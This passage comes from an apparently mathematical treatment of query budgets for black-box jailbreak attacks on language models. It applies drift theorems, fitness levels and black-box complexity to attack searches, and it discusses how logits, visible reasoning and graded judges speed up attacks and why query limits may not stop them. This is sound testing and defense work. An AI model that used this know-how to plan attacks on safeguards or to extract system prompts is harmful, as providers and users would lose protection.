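Summing these inequalities over $t = 0, 1, \dots, \tau$ leaves $E[X_0] - E[X_{\tau+1}]$ on the left, which is at most $E[X_0]$ because the potential is never negative. The right side is $\delta \sum_{t=0}^{\tau} \Pr(T > t)$, which approaches $\delta E[T]$ as $\tau$ grows, so $\delta E[T] \le E[X_0]$.

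The bound requires that the potential never go below zero. Kötzing gives an example that starts at 1, stays there with probability $1 - 1/n$ and otherwise jumps to $1-n$. The average decrease per step is exactly 1, so dividing the starting value by the drift gives one step, but the expected time is $n$. A classifier's margin behaves like this if a successful change pushes it far past the decision boundary. A tester who uses the margin as a potential should therefore treat negative values as zero when measuring the drift.

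The fitness-level theorem follows from additive drift with a suitable potential. For a search in level $i$, let the potential be the sum of the waiting times still to come:

$$X = \frac{1}{p_i} + \frac{1}{p_{i+1}} + \dots + \frac{1}{p_{m-1}}.$$

With probability at least $p_i$, the next query reaches a higher level and removes at least $1/p_i$ from this sum. The drift is therefore at least $p_i \cdot 1/p_i = 1$, so the expected number of queries is at most the starting potential.

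Lehre and Witt (2018), in *General Drift Analysis with Tail Bounds*, derive fitness levels from variable drift instead. Their argument requires the drift to shrink as the search gets closer to the target, so it covers only cases where each level is at least as hard to leave as the one before. The potential above has no such restriction. This matters for attacks because the hard part may come early. A model may refuse almost everything at first, then comply more and more easily once a prompt gets past the refusal.

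### When progress slows near the goal

Additive drift uses a single rate of progress for the whole search, which has to be the slowest. On OneMax, with the number of wrong bits $s$ as the potential, the potential falls by at least $s/(en)$ per query on average. This rate is lowest at $s = 1$, where it is $1/(en)$, so the upper bound is $n \cdot en$. For $n = 50$, that is about 6,800 queries, compared with 612 from fitness levels.

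The variable drift theorem allows the speed to depend on the distance. Suppose that the drift at potential $s$ is at least $h(s)$, where $h$ is positive and increasing, and let $a$ be the smallest positive value of the potential. At speed $h$, the trip from $x$ down to 0 takes the time

$$g(x) = \frac{a}{h(a)} + \int_a^x \frac{du}{h(u)},$$

and the theorem says that $E[T] \le E[g(X_0)]$. Lengler's proof uses the travel time $g$ as a new potential. For a step from $s$ to $r$, he shows that

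$$g(s) - g(r) \ge \frac{s-r}{h(s)}.$$

A step towards the goal crosses distances at which $h$ is at most $h(s)$, so it lowers $g$ by at least $1/h(s)$ per unit of distance. A step backwards crosses distances at which $h$ is at least $h(s)$, so it raises $g$ by at most $1/h(s)$ per unit. Since the expected progress per query is at least $h(s)$, $g$ falls by at least 1 per query on average, and the additive drift theorem completes the proof.

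The most common case is multiplicative drift, in which the potential falls by at least a fixed fraction $\delta$ of its current value. Setting $h(s) = \delta s$ gives

$$E[T] \le \frac{1 + E[\ln(X_0/a)]}{\delta}.$$

For OneMax, $\delta = 1/(en)$ and $a = 1$. In the worst case, the search starts with every bit wrong and the bound is $en(1 + \ln n)$, about 668 queries for $n = 50$. This is slightly above the 612 from fitness levels because $1 + \ln n$ exceeds the sum $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n$. A random string has 25 wrong bits on average. *Anytime Analysis on BinVal* (2026) states the theorem with $\ln E[X_0]$ in place of $E[\ln X_0]$, so this average can be used directly, which lowers the bound to about 573.

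Kötzing also proves a version that needs no bit strings at all. Suppose a failure requires $n$ conditions, each missing condition is met with probability at least $p$ on the next query, and the search never loses a condition once it is met. The expected number of missing conditions then falls by at least a fraction $p$ per query, so

$$E[T] \le \frac{1 + \ln n}{p}.$$

The bound stays the same even if the conditions are correlated or one mutation tends to meet several of them together. With ten conditions and $p = 1/200$, it is about 660 queries. Doubling the number of conditions adds only 139 queries, whereas halving $p$ doubles the bound. A tester who wants a reliable budget should therefore put more effort into estimating $p$ than into counting conditions.

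### From an average to a budget

Markov's inequality turns a bound on the mean into a query budget for any search, but the budget is usually larger than necessary. For at least a 95 percent chance of success on OneMax, it gives $668/0.05$, or about 13,400 queries.

Multiplicative drift gives a much smaller budget without further assumptions. Suppose the potential starts at $s_0$, and choose any $r \ge 0$. With a budget of

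$$B = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(s_0/a) + r}{\delta} \right\rceil$$

queries, the search fails to finish in time with probability at most $e^{-r}$.

Doerr and Goldberg (2018) prove the bound in *Adaptive Drift Analysis* as follows. After $t$ steps, the expected potential is at most $(1-\delta)^t s_0$, which is at most $e^{-\delta t} s_0$. The potential is at least $a$ while the search is still running, so Markov's inequality, applied this time to the potential rather than $T$, shows that the search is still running after $t$ steps with probability at most $e^{-\delta t} s_0/a$. Setting $t = B$ makes this at most $e^{-r}$. The bound is still a standard tool, and *The (1 + 1)-EA in Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses it for a search whose target function changes over time.

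For OneMax with 50 bits and a 95 percent chance of success, $r = \ln 20 \approx 3$. The budget is

$$50e\,(\ln 20 + \ln 50) \approx 940 \text{ queries},$$

a fourteenth of what Markov's inequality requires. Extra certainty is cheap as well. Each tenfold cut in the risk that the budget runs out costs another 313 queries, while with Markov's inequality it multiplies the whole budget by ten.

Additive drift has no such general tail bound. Suppose each query is an independent sample that succeeds with probability $1/n$, and the potential is $n$ until the first success and 0 afterwards. The drift is exactly 1, so the theorem gives the correct mean of $n$ queries. But about 13.5 percent of runs take more than $2n$ queries, and a 95 percent chance of success needs about $3n$. A process that starts at $n$ and moves down by exactly 1 at each step has the same drift but always takes $n$ steps. Distinguishing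 the two requires knowing the sizes of the steps as well as their average.

For LeadingOnes, fitness levels can bound the probability of exceeding a given budget. *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* develops the idea that the total time is no more likely to exceed any budget than a sum of independent waiting times is. For 50 levels with a chance of $1/(50e)$ each, that sum stays below about 8,450 with probability 95 percent. Markov's inequality gives about 136,000 for the same probability. Witt (2013), in *The Fitness Level Method with Tail Bounds*, quotes an earlier formula that gives about 14,400 here, because it starts at twice the mean. He then proves tail bounds without that restriction.

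| Queries with 50 bits | OneMax | LeadingOnes |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the mean from fitness levels | 612 | 6,800 |
| Bound on the mean from additive drift | 6,800 | 6,800 |
| Bound on the mean from multiplicative drift | 668 | – |
| Exact mean | – | 2,140 |
| 95 percent budget from Markov's inequality | 13,400 | 136,000 |
| 95 percent budget from a tail bound | 940 | 8,450 |

A tester who has only a bound on the mean can restart the attack to get a smaller query budget than Markov's inequality gives for a single run. In the earlier example with $E[T] \le 2{,}000$, a 90 percent chance of success took 20,000 queries in a single run. Suppose the tester instead stops after 6,325 queries if there is no failure yet and starts again from a fresh random string. Each run finds no failure with probability at most $2{,}000/6{,}325 \approx 0.316$, so both find none with probability at most 0.1, and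 together they use at most 12,650 queries. This requires two independent runs against the same target. It would not work if the bound on the mean were an average over many requests, because both runs would probably fail on a hard request.

### Attacks with populations

Many attacks make several children before they choose which to keep. If the search never loses its best candidate, the fitness-level method needs only a small correction. Suppose that each generation consists of $\lambda$ children, each with an independent chance of at least $p_i$ of reaching a higher level. The generation succeeds with probability at least $1-(1-p_i)^\lambda$, and a short calculation shows that the search spends at most

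$$\frac{\lambda}{1-(1-p_i)^\lambda} \le \frac{1}{p_i} + \lambda$$

queries in level $i$. The extra $\lambda$ covers children that the attack generates after one of them has already succeeded. On LeadingOnes with 50 bits, making 50 children at a time adds at most 2,500 queries to the bound of 6,800. On OneMax it adds the same 2,500 to a bound of only 612, because there most levels need just a few queries. Large generations are wasteful when improvements are easy to find, which fits the finding of Alzantot and colleagues that GenAttack needed fewer queries with a population of six than with larger ones.

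Some genetic algorithms replace the whole population in every generation and can lose their best candidate. *Level-Based Analysis of Genetic Algorithms and Other Search Processes* (Corus, Dang and colleagues, 2016) proves the level-based theorem, which applies to these algorithms. The theorem covers any search that draws all $\lambda$ members of the next generation independently from one distribution, which may depend on the current population in any way. This distribution combines the effects of selection, crossover and mutation.

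The levels $A_1, \dots, A_m$ are again ordered, though they need not follow the fitness. The theorem has three conditions, with parameters $\gamma_0 \in (0,1)$ and $\delta, z_j \in (0,1]$:

- If at least a share $\gamma_0$ of the population is in level $j$ or higher, each new candidate lands above level $j$ with probability at least $z_j$. So once enough of the population has arrived at a level, the search can discover the next one.
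- If, in addition, a share of at least $\gamma$ is already above level $j$, for any $\gamma$ up to $\gamma_0$, each new candidate lands there with probability at least $(1+\delta)\gamma$. Good candidates therefore tend to multiply. This condition applies to every level except the last two.
- The population is large enough that chance is unlikely to wipe out the good candidates. With $z_*$ as the smallest $z_j$, it must satisfy $\lambda \ge \frac{4}{\gamma_0\delta^2}\ln\frac{128m}{z_*\delta^2}$.

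Under these conditions, the expected number of candidates that the search creates before it reaches the top level is at most

$$E[T] \le \frac{8}{\delta^2}\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}\left(\lambda \ln\frac{6\delta\lambda}{4+z_j\delta\lambda} + \frac{1}{z_j}\right).$$

The last term is the familiar waiting time for a discovery. The logarithmic term is the cost of spreading a discovery through the population.

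Corus and colleagues illustrate this with a search for the number $n$ among the integers from 1 to $n$. To make a new candidate, the search picks a random member of the better half of the population, then adds 1, subtracts $c$ or leaves the number alone, each with probability 1/3. If $c$ is large, the average mutation moves a candidate back a long way, and a search that kept only one candidate and accepted every change would seldom get far. But with a population of size $\lambda \ge 72(\ln n + 9)$, the search reaches $n$ after order $n\lambda$ candidates, for any $c$ up to $n$, because selection discards the candidates that fell back and enough of the others survive.

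The theorem is useful for showing which settings of a genetic attack are workable, but its bounds are too high to use for setting a budget. With ten levels to climb, $z_j = 0.01$ for each, $\delta = 0.5$ and $\gamma_0 = 0.25$, the population must have at least 848 members, and a population of exactly that size gives a bound of about 1.6 million queries. A search with one parent that has the same 0.01 chance of climbing each level and never falls back a level has a bound of 1,000 queries.

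*Multiplicative Up-Drift* (2019) later reduced the dependence on $1/\delta$ from quadratic to linear, both in the time and in the required population size. But the version that Kötzing gives has a constant factor of 56,000. With the same levels, $z_j$, $\delta$ and $\gamma_0$ as above, it requires a population of at least about 34,400, and the bound at that size is about 690 billion queries. For setting a budget, where only the value of the bound matters, this is worse than the earlier result despite the better growth rate.

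### How loose a correct bound can be

Part of the looseness can come from the choice of potential. Lengler considers a local search that flips exactly one random bit per step on a function called BinVal, where the bits are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the potential is the value still missing from the score, it shrinks by a fraction $1/n$ per step on average, and for 50 bits multiplicative drift gives a bound of about 1,780 queries. If the potential is the number of wrong bits, it shrinks by the same fraction but starts at 50 at most instead of about $2^{50}$, so the bound is about 246. Both bounds are correct, but the first is looser because one wrong high-value bit leaves the score far short even when the search is a single flip from the goal.

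A judge model's score can be misleading in the same way. A prompt graded 1 out of 5 may be one edit away from a complete failure, while one graded 4 may be a dead end. The distance to the top grade is an obvious choice of potential function, but it may not be a good one.

Large jumps can also make a drift bound too high. In another of Lengler's examples, the search jumps directly to the optimum with probability $1/n$ in every step and otherwise flips one bit, so its expected time is at most $n$ steps. For 50 bits, that is 50 steps, but variable drift with the number of wrong bits gives a bound of about 124. The theorem counts a jump from 30 wrong bits to none as 30 units of progress at the current speed, though the jump also skips the slow last bits. Attacks in which an attacker model rewrites the whole prompt may often make such jumps. For these attacks, it is worth using the lower of the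 drift bound and $1/p$, where $p$ is the smallest chance of finding a failure in the next step from any prompt the search might hold.

Looseness can also come from the inequalities in a proof, and some recent proofs by AI agents show how much. In *Agentic Algorithm Design*, Lehre had language models design search algorithms and prove bounds on their runtimes in Lean, a system that checks each step of a proof by computer. The agents had to choose a potential between 0 and 1, together with numbers $\varepsilon$ and $p$, and prove three things about each query made before the optimum is found:

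- the potential falls by at least $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $p$;
- it rises with probability at most $p/2$;
- it rises by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\varepsilon p/4$.

The average gain is then at least $\varepsilon p$. Small rises reduce it by at most $\varepsilon p/2$ and large ones by at most $\varepsilon p/4$, so the drift is at least $\varepsilon p/4$. By the additive drift theorem, $E[T] \le 4/(\varepsilon p)$.

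For LeadingOnes, an agent using Claude Opus 5.5 designed a variant of the (1+1) EA that flips each bit with probability $1/(f+2)$, where $f$ is the current fitness. This is nearly the best possible rule of its kind. The agent proved that the expected runtime is at most $4(n+1)(n+2)^2$, or about 550,000 queries for 50 bits. The true expected runtime is close to $(e/4)n^2$, or about 1,700 queries. At the speed reported in *FlipJev*, roughly 65,000 queries an hour, a tester who relied on the proven bound would set aside eight and a half hours for a search that takes less than two minutes on average.

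Lehre traced the missing factor of $n$ to the step where the agent needed a lower bound on the probability that a mutation leaves all the leading correct bits unchanged. The agent used a bound of about $1/n$, but the probability is always at least $1/e$. After Lehre added a sharper inequality to the problem description, an agent proved a bound of $4e(n+1)(n+2)$ queries for an algorithm with the same mutation rule, which is about 28,800 queries for 50 bits.

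That is still 17 times too high. The three conditions allow for setbacks, which this search never has, and allowing for them raises the bound by a factor of 4. Additive drift treats every level as if it were the slowest, which roughly doubles the bound. The proof also counts time at every level, although the search visits only half of them, which doubles it again. Together these account for a factor of about 16, and the rest comes from using $(n+1)(n+2)$ instead of $n^2$.

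On OneMax, an agent proved a bound of order $n^3$ for an algorithm that needs only order $n \log n$. Lehre attributes this gap partly to the rules he had set, which did not allow multiplicative drift. Lean correctly accepted all of these proofs, because an upper bound can be correct and still be far above the true runtime. A tester who gets a bound from a proof, whether a person or a machine wrote it, should check which inequalities the proof uses before paying for the queries.

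## Computing a lower bound: what no attacker can avoid

A defender who limits the number of queries per user needs a lower bound that covers every attack, because a bound for one algorithm can be badly wrong for another. On OneMax with 50 bits, the (1+1) EA needs about 440 queries on average, but an attacker who flips the bits one at a time and keeps each flip that raises the score needs at most 51. A limit of 100 queries would therefore usually stop the (1+1) EA but would never stop the bit-by-bit attack.

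### Bounds for one algorithm

Fitness levels also give lower bounds if the analyst weights each waiting time by the probability of visiting the level, as in the exact calculation for LeadingOnes. Doerr and Kötzing (2021), in *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy*, prove the general result. For each level $i$ below the top, let $p_i$ be an upper bound on the probability that the next query leaves the level, and let $v_i$ be a lower bound on the probability that the search ever visits it. If the search never drops to a lower level, then

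$$E[T] \ge \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \frac{v_i}{p_i}.$$

The proof adds up the time spent in each level to get the total time. The search visits level $i$ with probability at least $v_i$, and once there it spends at least $1/p_i$ queries on average.

The lower and upper bounds match on LeadingOnes but not on OneMax. For a OneMax search that starts with 25 of 50 bits correct, the method bounds the mean between about 280 and 513 queries. A much harder calculation by other researchers, which Doerr and Kötzing quote, gives about 440 for a random start.

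Jump is a more useful example for a defender, because its score misleads the search. With $|x|$ as the number of ones in the string and $k$ as the width of the gap,

$$\text{Jump}(x) = \begin{cases} |x| + k & \text{if } |x| \le n-k \text{ or } |x| = n,\\ n - |x| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Strings with fewer than $k$ wrong bits, apart from the optimum, form a valley of low scores. The (1+1) EA rejects them once it has a better string, so it has to flip the last $k$ wrong bits, and no others, in one mutation. The probability of this is $n^{-k}(1-1/n)^{n-k}$, or one in 15.8 million for $n = 50$ and $k = 4$. The search can avoid needing this mutation only if it starts in the valley and goes straight from there to the optimum. Doerr and Kötzing prove that the probability of this is at most of order $2^{-n}$ for every $k$. The mean number of queries for these values is therefore at least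 about 15.8 million.

### Searches that move away from a failure

The mean of $T$ can be large even when most runs are short, so a defender who allows $B$ queries needs to know that $\Pr(T \le B)$ is small.

The negative drift theorem, in the form that Lengler gives, provides a bound of this kind for searches that tend to move away from a failure. Suppose the search starts at a distance of at least $bn$ and has to come within $an$, where $0 < a < b$. The theorem has two conditions, with positive constants $\delta$, $\eta$ and $r$:

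- Between these two distances, the search moves away on average, whatever happened before: $E[X_t - X_{t+1} \mid \text{history}] \le -\delta$.
- Large steps are exponentially rare: $\Pr(|X_t - X_{t+1}| \ge j \mid \text{history}) \le r/(1+\eta)^j$ for every $j \ge 0$.

Then there is a constant $c > 0$ such that, for all large enough $n$, the search succeeds within $e^{cn}$ steps with probability at most $e^{-cn}$.

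For example, the (1+1) EA on OneMax meets both conditions if it accepts every child. When at most a quarter of the bits are wrong, a mutation spoils on average at least half a bit more than it repairs, and it rarely flips many bits at once. The time is therefore exponential in $n$. With 50 bits, the search needs on the order of $10^{15}$ queries, compared with 440 if it rejects worse children.

The condition on large steps matters because a search can move away from failures on average and still find one quickly. For example, a search at distance 50 might move one unit further away in 99 queries out of 100 and jump straight to a failure in the other. Its average movement is about half a unit away from the failure, but it finds one after 100 queries on average. An attacker model that rewrites whole prompts may make jumps like this, so a defender cannot infer that a model is safe even if most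 rewrites make the score worse. The theorem in this form also leaves $c$ unspecified, so it can show that a particular attack scales badly but cannot provide a number for a rate limit.

### Black-box complexity

To cover every attacker, theorists compare all possible algorithms on a whole class of functions. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, defines the black-box complexity of a class $\mathcal{F}$ as

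$$\inf_A \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} E[T(A,f)].$$

For each algorithm, take the function in the class on which it needs the most queries on average. The black-box complexity of the class is the lowest such average that any algorithm can achieve. The algorithm can be designed for the class, store every answer and do unlimited computation between queries, but it isn't told which function in the class it is querying.

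Because the bound counts only queries, not computation, a problem can be very hard to compute and still need few queries. Finding the largest group of people in a network who all know each other is NP-hard. But with 50 people, an algorithm can ask about each of the 1,225 pairs, work out the answer offline and submit it as query 1,226. A query limit alone therefore does not necessarily stop an attacker with a lot of computing power.

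Most proofs of lower bounds use Yao's minimax principle. The analyst draws the function at random from the class and works out how many queries the best deterministic algorithm needs on average. Every algorithm, even a randomised one, needs at least that many queries on average on its worst function.

Needle shows how the principle works. One input in a set $S$ scores 1 and all the others score 0. If the position of the needle is random, every unsuccessful query rules out one input and reveals nothing else. A searcher who never repeats a query is equally likely to find the needle at any position in their list, so the mean is

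$$\frac{|S|+1}{2}.$$

With $M$ failing inputs in random positions, the failures divide the searcher's list into $M+1$ stretches of harmless inputs with the same average length. The searcher has to get through the first stretch and then send one more query, which gives a mean of

$$\frac{|S|-M}{M+1} + 1 = \frac{|S|+1}{M+1}.$$

Suppose $|S| = 2^{20}$, or about a million inputs. If only one input is a failure, finding it takes about 524,000 queries on average. If 1,000 are failures, finding one takes about 1,048. The effect on a rate limit is even larger, because a defender who wants to keep the attacker's chance of success below 1 percent could allow 10,485 queries with one failure but only ten with 1,000.

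A searcher who samples at random and may repeat inputs needs $|S|/M$ queries on average. Avoiding repeats halves that number when there is only one failure, but with 1,000 failures it saves about one query out of 1,049. This is another reason plain resampling can compete with more elaborate attacks when failures are common and the feedback doesn't guide the search.

These figures assume that the attacker has no idea where the failures are. If the attacker instead has a list of $L$ inputs that includes at least one failure for every function in the class, trying them in random order takes at most $(L+1)/2$ queries on average, however large the input space is. For example, if at least one of eight templates works against each model that a defender might deploy, the attacker needs at most 4.5 queries on average. This is plausible, given that CodeAttack's eight templates succeeded on 90.7 percent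 of requests in the comparison by He and colleagues.

Choosing the class is therefore the hard part of a universal lower bound. A class containing only models that share a weakness gives a tiny bound. If the class treats every prompt as equally likely to fail, the bound is huge but may not describe any real attacker. A defender also has to measure whether the deployed model's feedback is as uninformative as Needle's.

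### How restrictions on the attacker change the bound

A lower bound can apply to a broad family of algorithms that share a restriction, rather than to one algorithm or to all of them. One common restriction is unbiased mutation, which treats all positions in the string alike and treats 0 and 1 alike. With one parent, any unbiased operator amounts to choosing a number $r$ from some distribution and then flipping $r$ bits chosen uniformly at random. Another common restriction is elitism, which means the search never replaces its parent with a worse child.

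Together these restrictions make Jump hard. Once a search with one parent is outside the valley, elitism keeps it out, so at least $k$ bits are wrong until it finds the optimum. From a string with exactly $k$ wrong bits, the best unbiased choice is to flip exactly $k$ bits every time. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose them and only one is right. If more bits are wrong, the chance is even smaller, except close to the exact opposite of the optimum, where a random start almost never lands. The expected time is therefore at least about

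$$\binom{50}{4} = 230{,}300$$

queries for $n = 50$ and $k = 4$. Doerr reports that $\binom{n}{k}$ is the right order for this family of searches in general.

A search can come close to this bound even when the width of the gap is unknown. Krejca and Witt (2024), in *A Flexible Evolutionary Algorithm With Dynamic Mutation Rate Archive*, describe an algorithm that stores the values of $r$ that have worked before and tries larger ones when it gets stuck. For gaps that are small compared with $n/\log n$, it needs about $2\binom{n}{k}$ queries. Krejca and Witt call this optimal up to a factor of about two among algorithms that use unbiased mutation with one parent, but this holds only if the algorithms are also elitist.

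Without elitism, Jump is easy for an attacker who knows its shape. With 50 bits and a gap of four, the scores 1, 2 and 3 occur only in the valley, when 49, 48 and 47 bits are correct, respectively. Every other score also corresponds to exactly one number of correct bits, so the attacker can convert any score into that number and then fix the bits one at a time, as on OneMax.

| Searcher, with 50 bits | OneMax | Jump with a gap of 4 |
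|---|---|---|
| (1+1) EA, mean | about 440 | about 15.8 million |
| Best elitist search with one parent and unbiased mutation | about 180 | at least about 230,300 |
| Attacker who knows the shape and tests bits one by one | at most 51 | at most 51 |

A real attacker need not follow either restriction. ContextualJailbreak keeps failed attempts in its pool, and a language model that rewrites prompts is biased towards some words and phrases. The lower bound of 230,300 queries covers only algorithms that follow both restrictions, so it is not a safe rate limit.

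Wang, Zheng and Doerr (2021), in *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory*, removed such restrictions one at a time on a relative of LeadingOnes in which the score can point the wrong way within each pair of bits. They proved that elitist search with one parent and unbiased mutation needs order $n^3$ queries. Order $n^2$ is enough if the search may accept worse children, and order $n \log n$ if it may also combine information from many earlier strings. For $n = 50$, ignoring constant factors, these are 125,000, 2,500 and about 200 queries. The constants matter, because the $n^2$ method was the fastest in their experiments at reasonable sizes. Still, each lower bound stopped holding once the searcher could do something the proof had ruled out.

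A different version of Jump remains hard for everybody. It hides the optimum at a random place near a point that is easy to find, and the scores reveal nothing about the direction. If the optimum is at most four flips away from that point in a 50-bit string, there are

$$1 + 50 + 1{,}225 + 19{,}600 + 230{,}300 = 251{,}176$$

possible places. Every algorithm then needs at least about 125,600 queries on average, even if it knows the nearby point from the start. This is Needle again on a smaller set. Elitism and unbiased mutation play no part in the bound, so a defender could rely on it if the failures of a model were really hidden in this way.

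### Counting the possible answers

There is a quick lower bound that needs no analysis of the search at all. Suppose any of the $|S|$ inputs could be the only failure, and each query has at most $a$ possible answers. After $t$ queries there are at most $a^t$ different sequences of answers, and the attacker has to tell $|S|$ cases apart. Doerr gives the resulting bound as

$$\lceil \log_a |S| \rceil - 1.$$

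Identifying one of $2^{50}$ strings takes 50 bits of information, and a yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit. OneMax on 50-bit strings has 51 possible scores, so each score provides at most about 5.7 bits, and the lower bound is eight queries.

For Needle with 50 bits the bound is 49 queries, but the true mean is about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$. Almost every answer is a no, which rules out only one string in a quadrillion, whereas the bound would be accurate if each answer halved the remaining candidates. The first query provides only about $4.6 \times 10^{-14}$ bits on average. Counting possible answers will usually give a defender a valid lower bound, but it may be too small to be useful.

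At the other extreme, a single detailed score can reveal the whole solution. On BinVal, where the bits are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, an attacker who knows each position's weight can use the score of one random string to work out which bits are correct, then submit the optimum as the second query. If they learn only how the strings rank against each other, they need more than $n-1$ queries, so at least 50 for a 50-bit string. The function is the same in both cases, and the number of queries differs only because of how much each answer reveals. A provider that shows users exact numerical scores could therefore reveal far more than one that shows only which of two outputs scored higher.

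### A proposed bound from bits leaked per query

A natural next step is to measure how much information each reply from a language model leaks, and to calculate a lower bound from that. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, attempt this. They consider a hidden property $T$ that the attacker wants to infer. (In this subsection $T$ is not the hitting time.) The attacker sees a signal $Z$ after each query, which may include the answer text, the logits (the raw scores behind the token probabilities) or the model's visible reasoning. The mutual information $I(Z;T)$ is the average number of bits that the signal reveals about the property. Kaneko and Baldwin state that every attack with error probability at most $\varepsilon$ needs at least

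$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I_{\max}}$$

queries, where $I_{\max}$ is the largest leak from any single query.

The formula cannot be right as stated. Suppose $T$ is the result of a fair coin toss, and the model reports it truthfully when asked. Each reply leaks one bit, so a single query identifies $T$ with no error, but for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the formula requires at least ten queries.

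The formula also fails when replies are noisy. Suppose each reply is independently correct with probability 90 percent, and so reveals about 0.53 bits. The formula then requires at least 19 queries for an error of 0.1 percent, but an attacker who asks nine times and takes the majority answer is wrong only about 0.09 percent of the time. With noisy replies, greater certainty does require more queries, and the number does grow with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, but the formula gives the wrong number.

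The proof misapplies Fano's inequality, which relates the error of a guess to the information behind it. To guess a fair binary property with error probability $\varepsilon$, the $N$ queries must leak at least $1 - H(\varepsilon)$ bits in total, where $H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$ is the uncertainty that may remain. This requirement approaches one bit as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller but never exceeds it, because a fair binary property contains only one bit of information. The proof wrongly uses $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty, as a lower bound on the information leaked.

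The paper also contains a version for a property with $K$ equally likely values, such as the exact text of a hidden system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model):

$$N \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I(Z;T)}.$$

This bound holds if the replies are independent once the property is fixed. It depends mainly on how much there is to learn. For a secret of 1,000 random bits, an error of 0.1 percent and one leaked bit per query, the bound is 998 queries. The formula with $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ also holds here, but it gives only ten.

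Adaptive attacks can break the independence assumption, because one reply may make the next query far more informative. Suppose the secret consists of a random ten-bit key and a random 1,024-bit message. One query returns the key. Every other query submits a guess at the key and returns the message if the guess is correct. At the start, asking for the key leaks ten bits, while guessing it leaks only about one bit on average, because a guess is correct once in 1,024 times. The largest leak is therefore ten bits, and the proof limits the total leak after two queries to 20 bits. But an attacker who asks for the key and then uses it learns all 1,034 bits. To cover adaptive attacks, $I_{\max}$ would have to be the largest leak given anything the attacker might already know.

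Even a correct bound of this type would apply to inferring a property, which is a different task from finding a failure. An attacker who already knows that exactly one of $2^{20}$ prompts makes a model fail has nothing left to infer about whether it can fail, but may still need half a million queries to find that prompt. An attacker can also find a failing prompt on the first try and learn almost nothing else about the model. Kaneko and Baldwin blur this distinction by defining $T$ in one place as a function of the model's reply, such as whether the attack succeeded, and in the theorem as a fixed hidden quantity that helps produce the reply.

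### What the leakage experiments measured

The experiments are more useful than the theorem. Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. They tried to extract system prompts, elicit harmful outputs and recover text that a model had been trained to forget, though they did not run all three tasks on the two closed models. They capped each attack at 2,000 queries. Attacks needed about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer text, about a hundred when the attacker also saw logits, and a few dozen when the reasoning was visible.

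To estimate the leak, the researchers trained a neural network to distinguish real pairs of signals and outcomes from mismatched ones. They then plotted the number of queries against the estimated leak on logarithmic scales and fitted a line for each model. A slope of −1 means that the number of queries halves when the leak doubles. For adaptive attacks, which use earlier replies to write later queries, the slopes ranged from −0.97 to −1.03. For attacks that only paraphrased a starting prompt, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26. Extra signals apparently help attackers only if their method uses them.

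The paper reports that none of the adaptive slopes differs significantly from −1, with every $p$-value above 0.05, but its table lists 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. The error is minor because each $p$-value in the table is the smallest from up to three tasks, and with that many tests one result below 0.05 is unremarkable.

The slopes are decent evidence that leakage and query counts are inversely related for these attacks. They are not evidence about the disputed factor $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, because multiplying all the query counts by the same number would leave every slope unchanged. The two adaptive methods were PAIR and greedy coordinate gradient, which in its usual form needs the model's gradients and so is not a black-box attack. If the averages count each failed run as 2,000 queries, the cap, then the figure of about a thousand for answer text is too low, for the same reason as the averages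 in the comparison of 11 attacks.

A provider could conclude from these results that some adaptive attacks need many times more queries when logits and reasoning are hidden. But it should not treat a thousand queries as the minimum for an attacker who sees only text. In the experiments by He and colleagues, ReNeLLM also saw only text, and it averaged 3.9 queries per request. The targets, requests and judge were different, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but a gap so large is hard to reconcile with any general minimum near a thousand.

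## Checking the feedback: graded scores, plateaus and noise

The query count depends only partly on the amount of feedback, which a provider can limit by hiding logits and reasoning from users. Feedback helps a search if inputs with higher scores tend to be fewer mutations away from a failure. The upper bounds for OneMax and LeadingOnes rely on this, so a tester has to check that it holds for the particular judge and model before using either bound.

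### Which test function fits which score

Needle is the obvious model for a pass/fail judge, but it is the most pessimistic one, and pass/fail feedback alone does not make a problem a Needle. In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that an automated attack had evaded deployed safeguards with one bit of feedback per query.

A graded judge can give different scores to outputs that get the same verdict from a pass/fail judge. He et al. used Llama Guard for yes-or-no verdicts and GPT-4o to grade the final output of each search from 0 to 1, using a rubric for refusal, specificity and convincingness. GPT-4o's grades came after the searches ended, so they did not guide the attacks. If a search did use such a grade, and the grade rose with each useful edit, OneMax would be a plausible model for edits that help independently and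 LeadingOnes for edits that help only in order.

A scale with few grades still gives large groups of inputs the same score. This causes the most trouble at the lowest grade. If every refusal gets that grade, a search that starts from refused inputs has no more guidance than a pass/fail judge would give it, until it finds an input the model doesn't refuse.

Token probabilities change with almost every edit, so ties are rare. If each edit shifts the log probability of a chosen response by an amount that doesn't depend on the other edits, the score is a weighted sum, and the (1+1) EA needs only about $en \ln n$ queries. But raising the score can lead the search away from failures. For example, if the chosen response is just an opening phrase, a model may produce the phrase and then refuse. A gap could then separate the highest-scoring inputs from the failures, as on Jump.

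### When the score rises but the failure gets no nearer

An experiment on attack prompts shows that fitness and potential can diverge. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) spent 15,000 queries per model mapping how three language models respond to such prompts. They sorted the prompts into a grid of 625 cells by two features of their wording, and the search kept the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. Two judge models scored the outputs from 0 to 1 for ten kinds of harm, and the highest-scoring kind determined the prompt's score.

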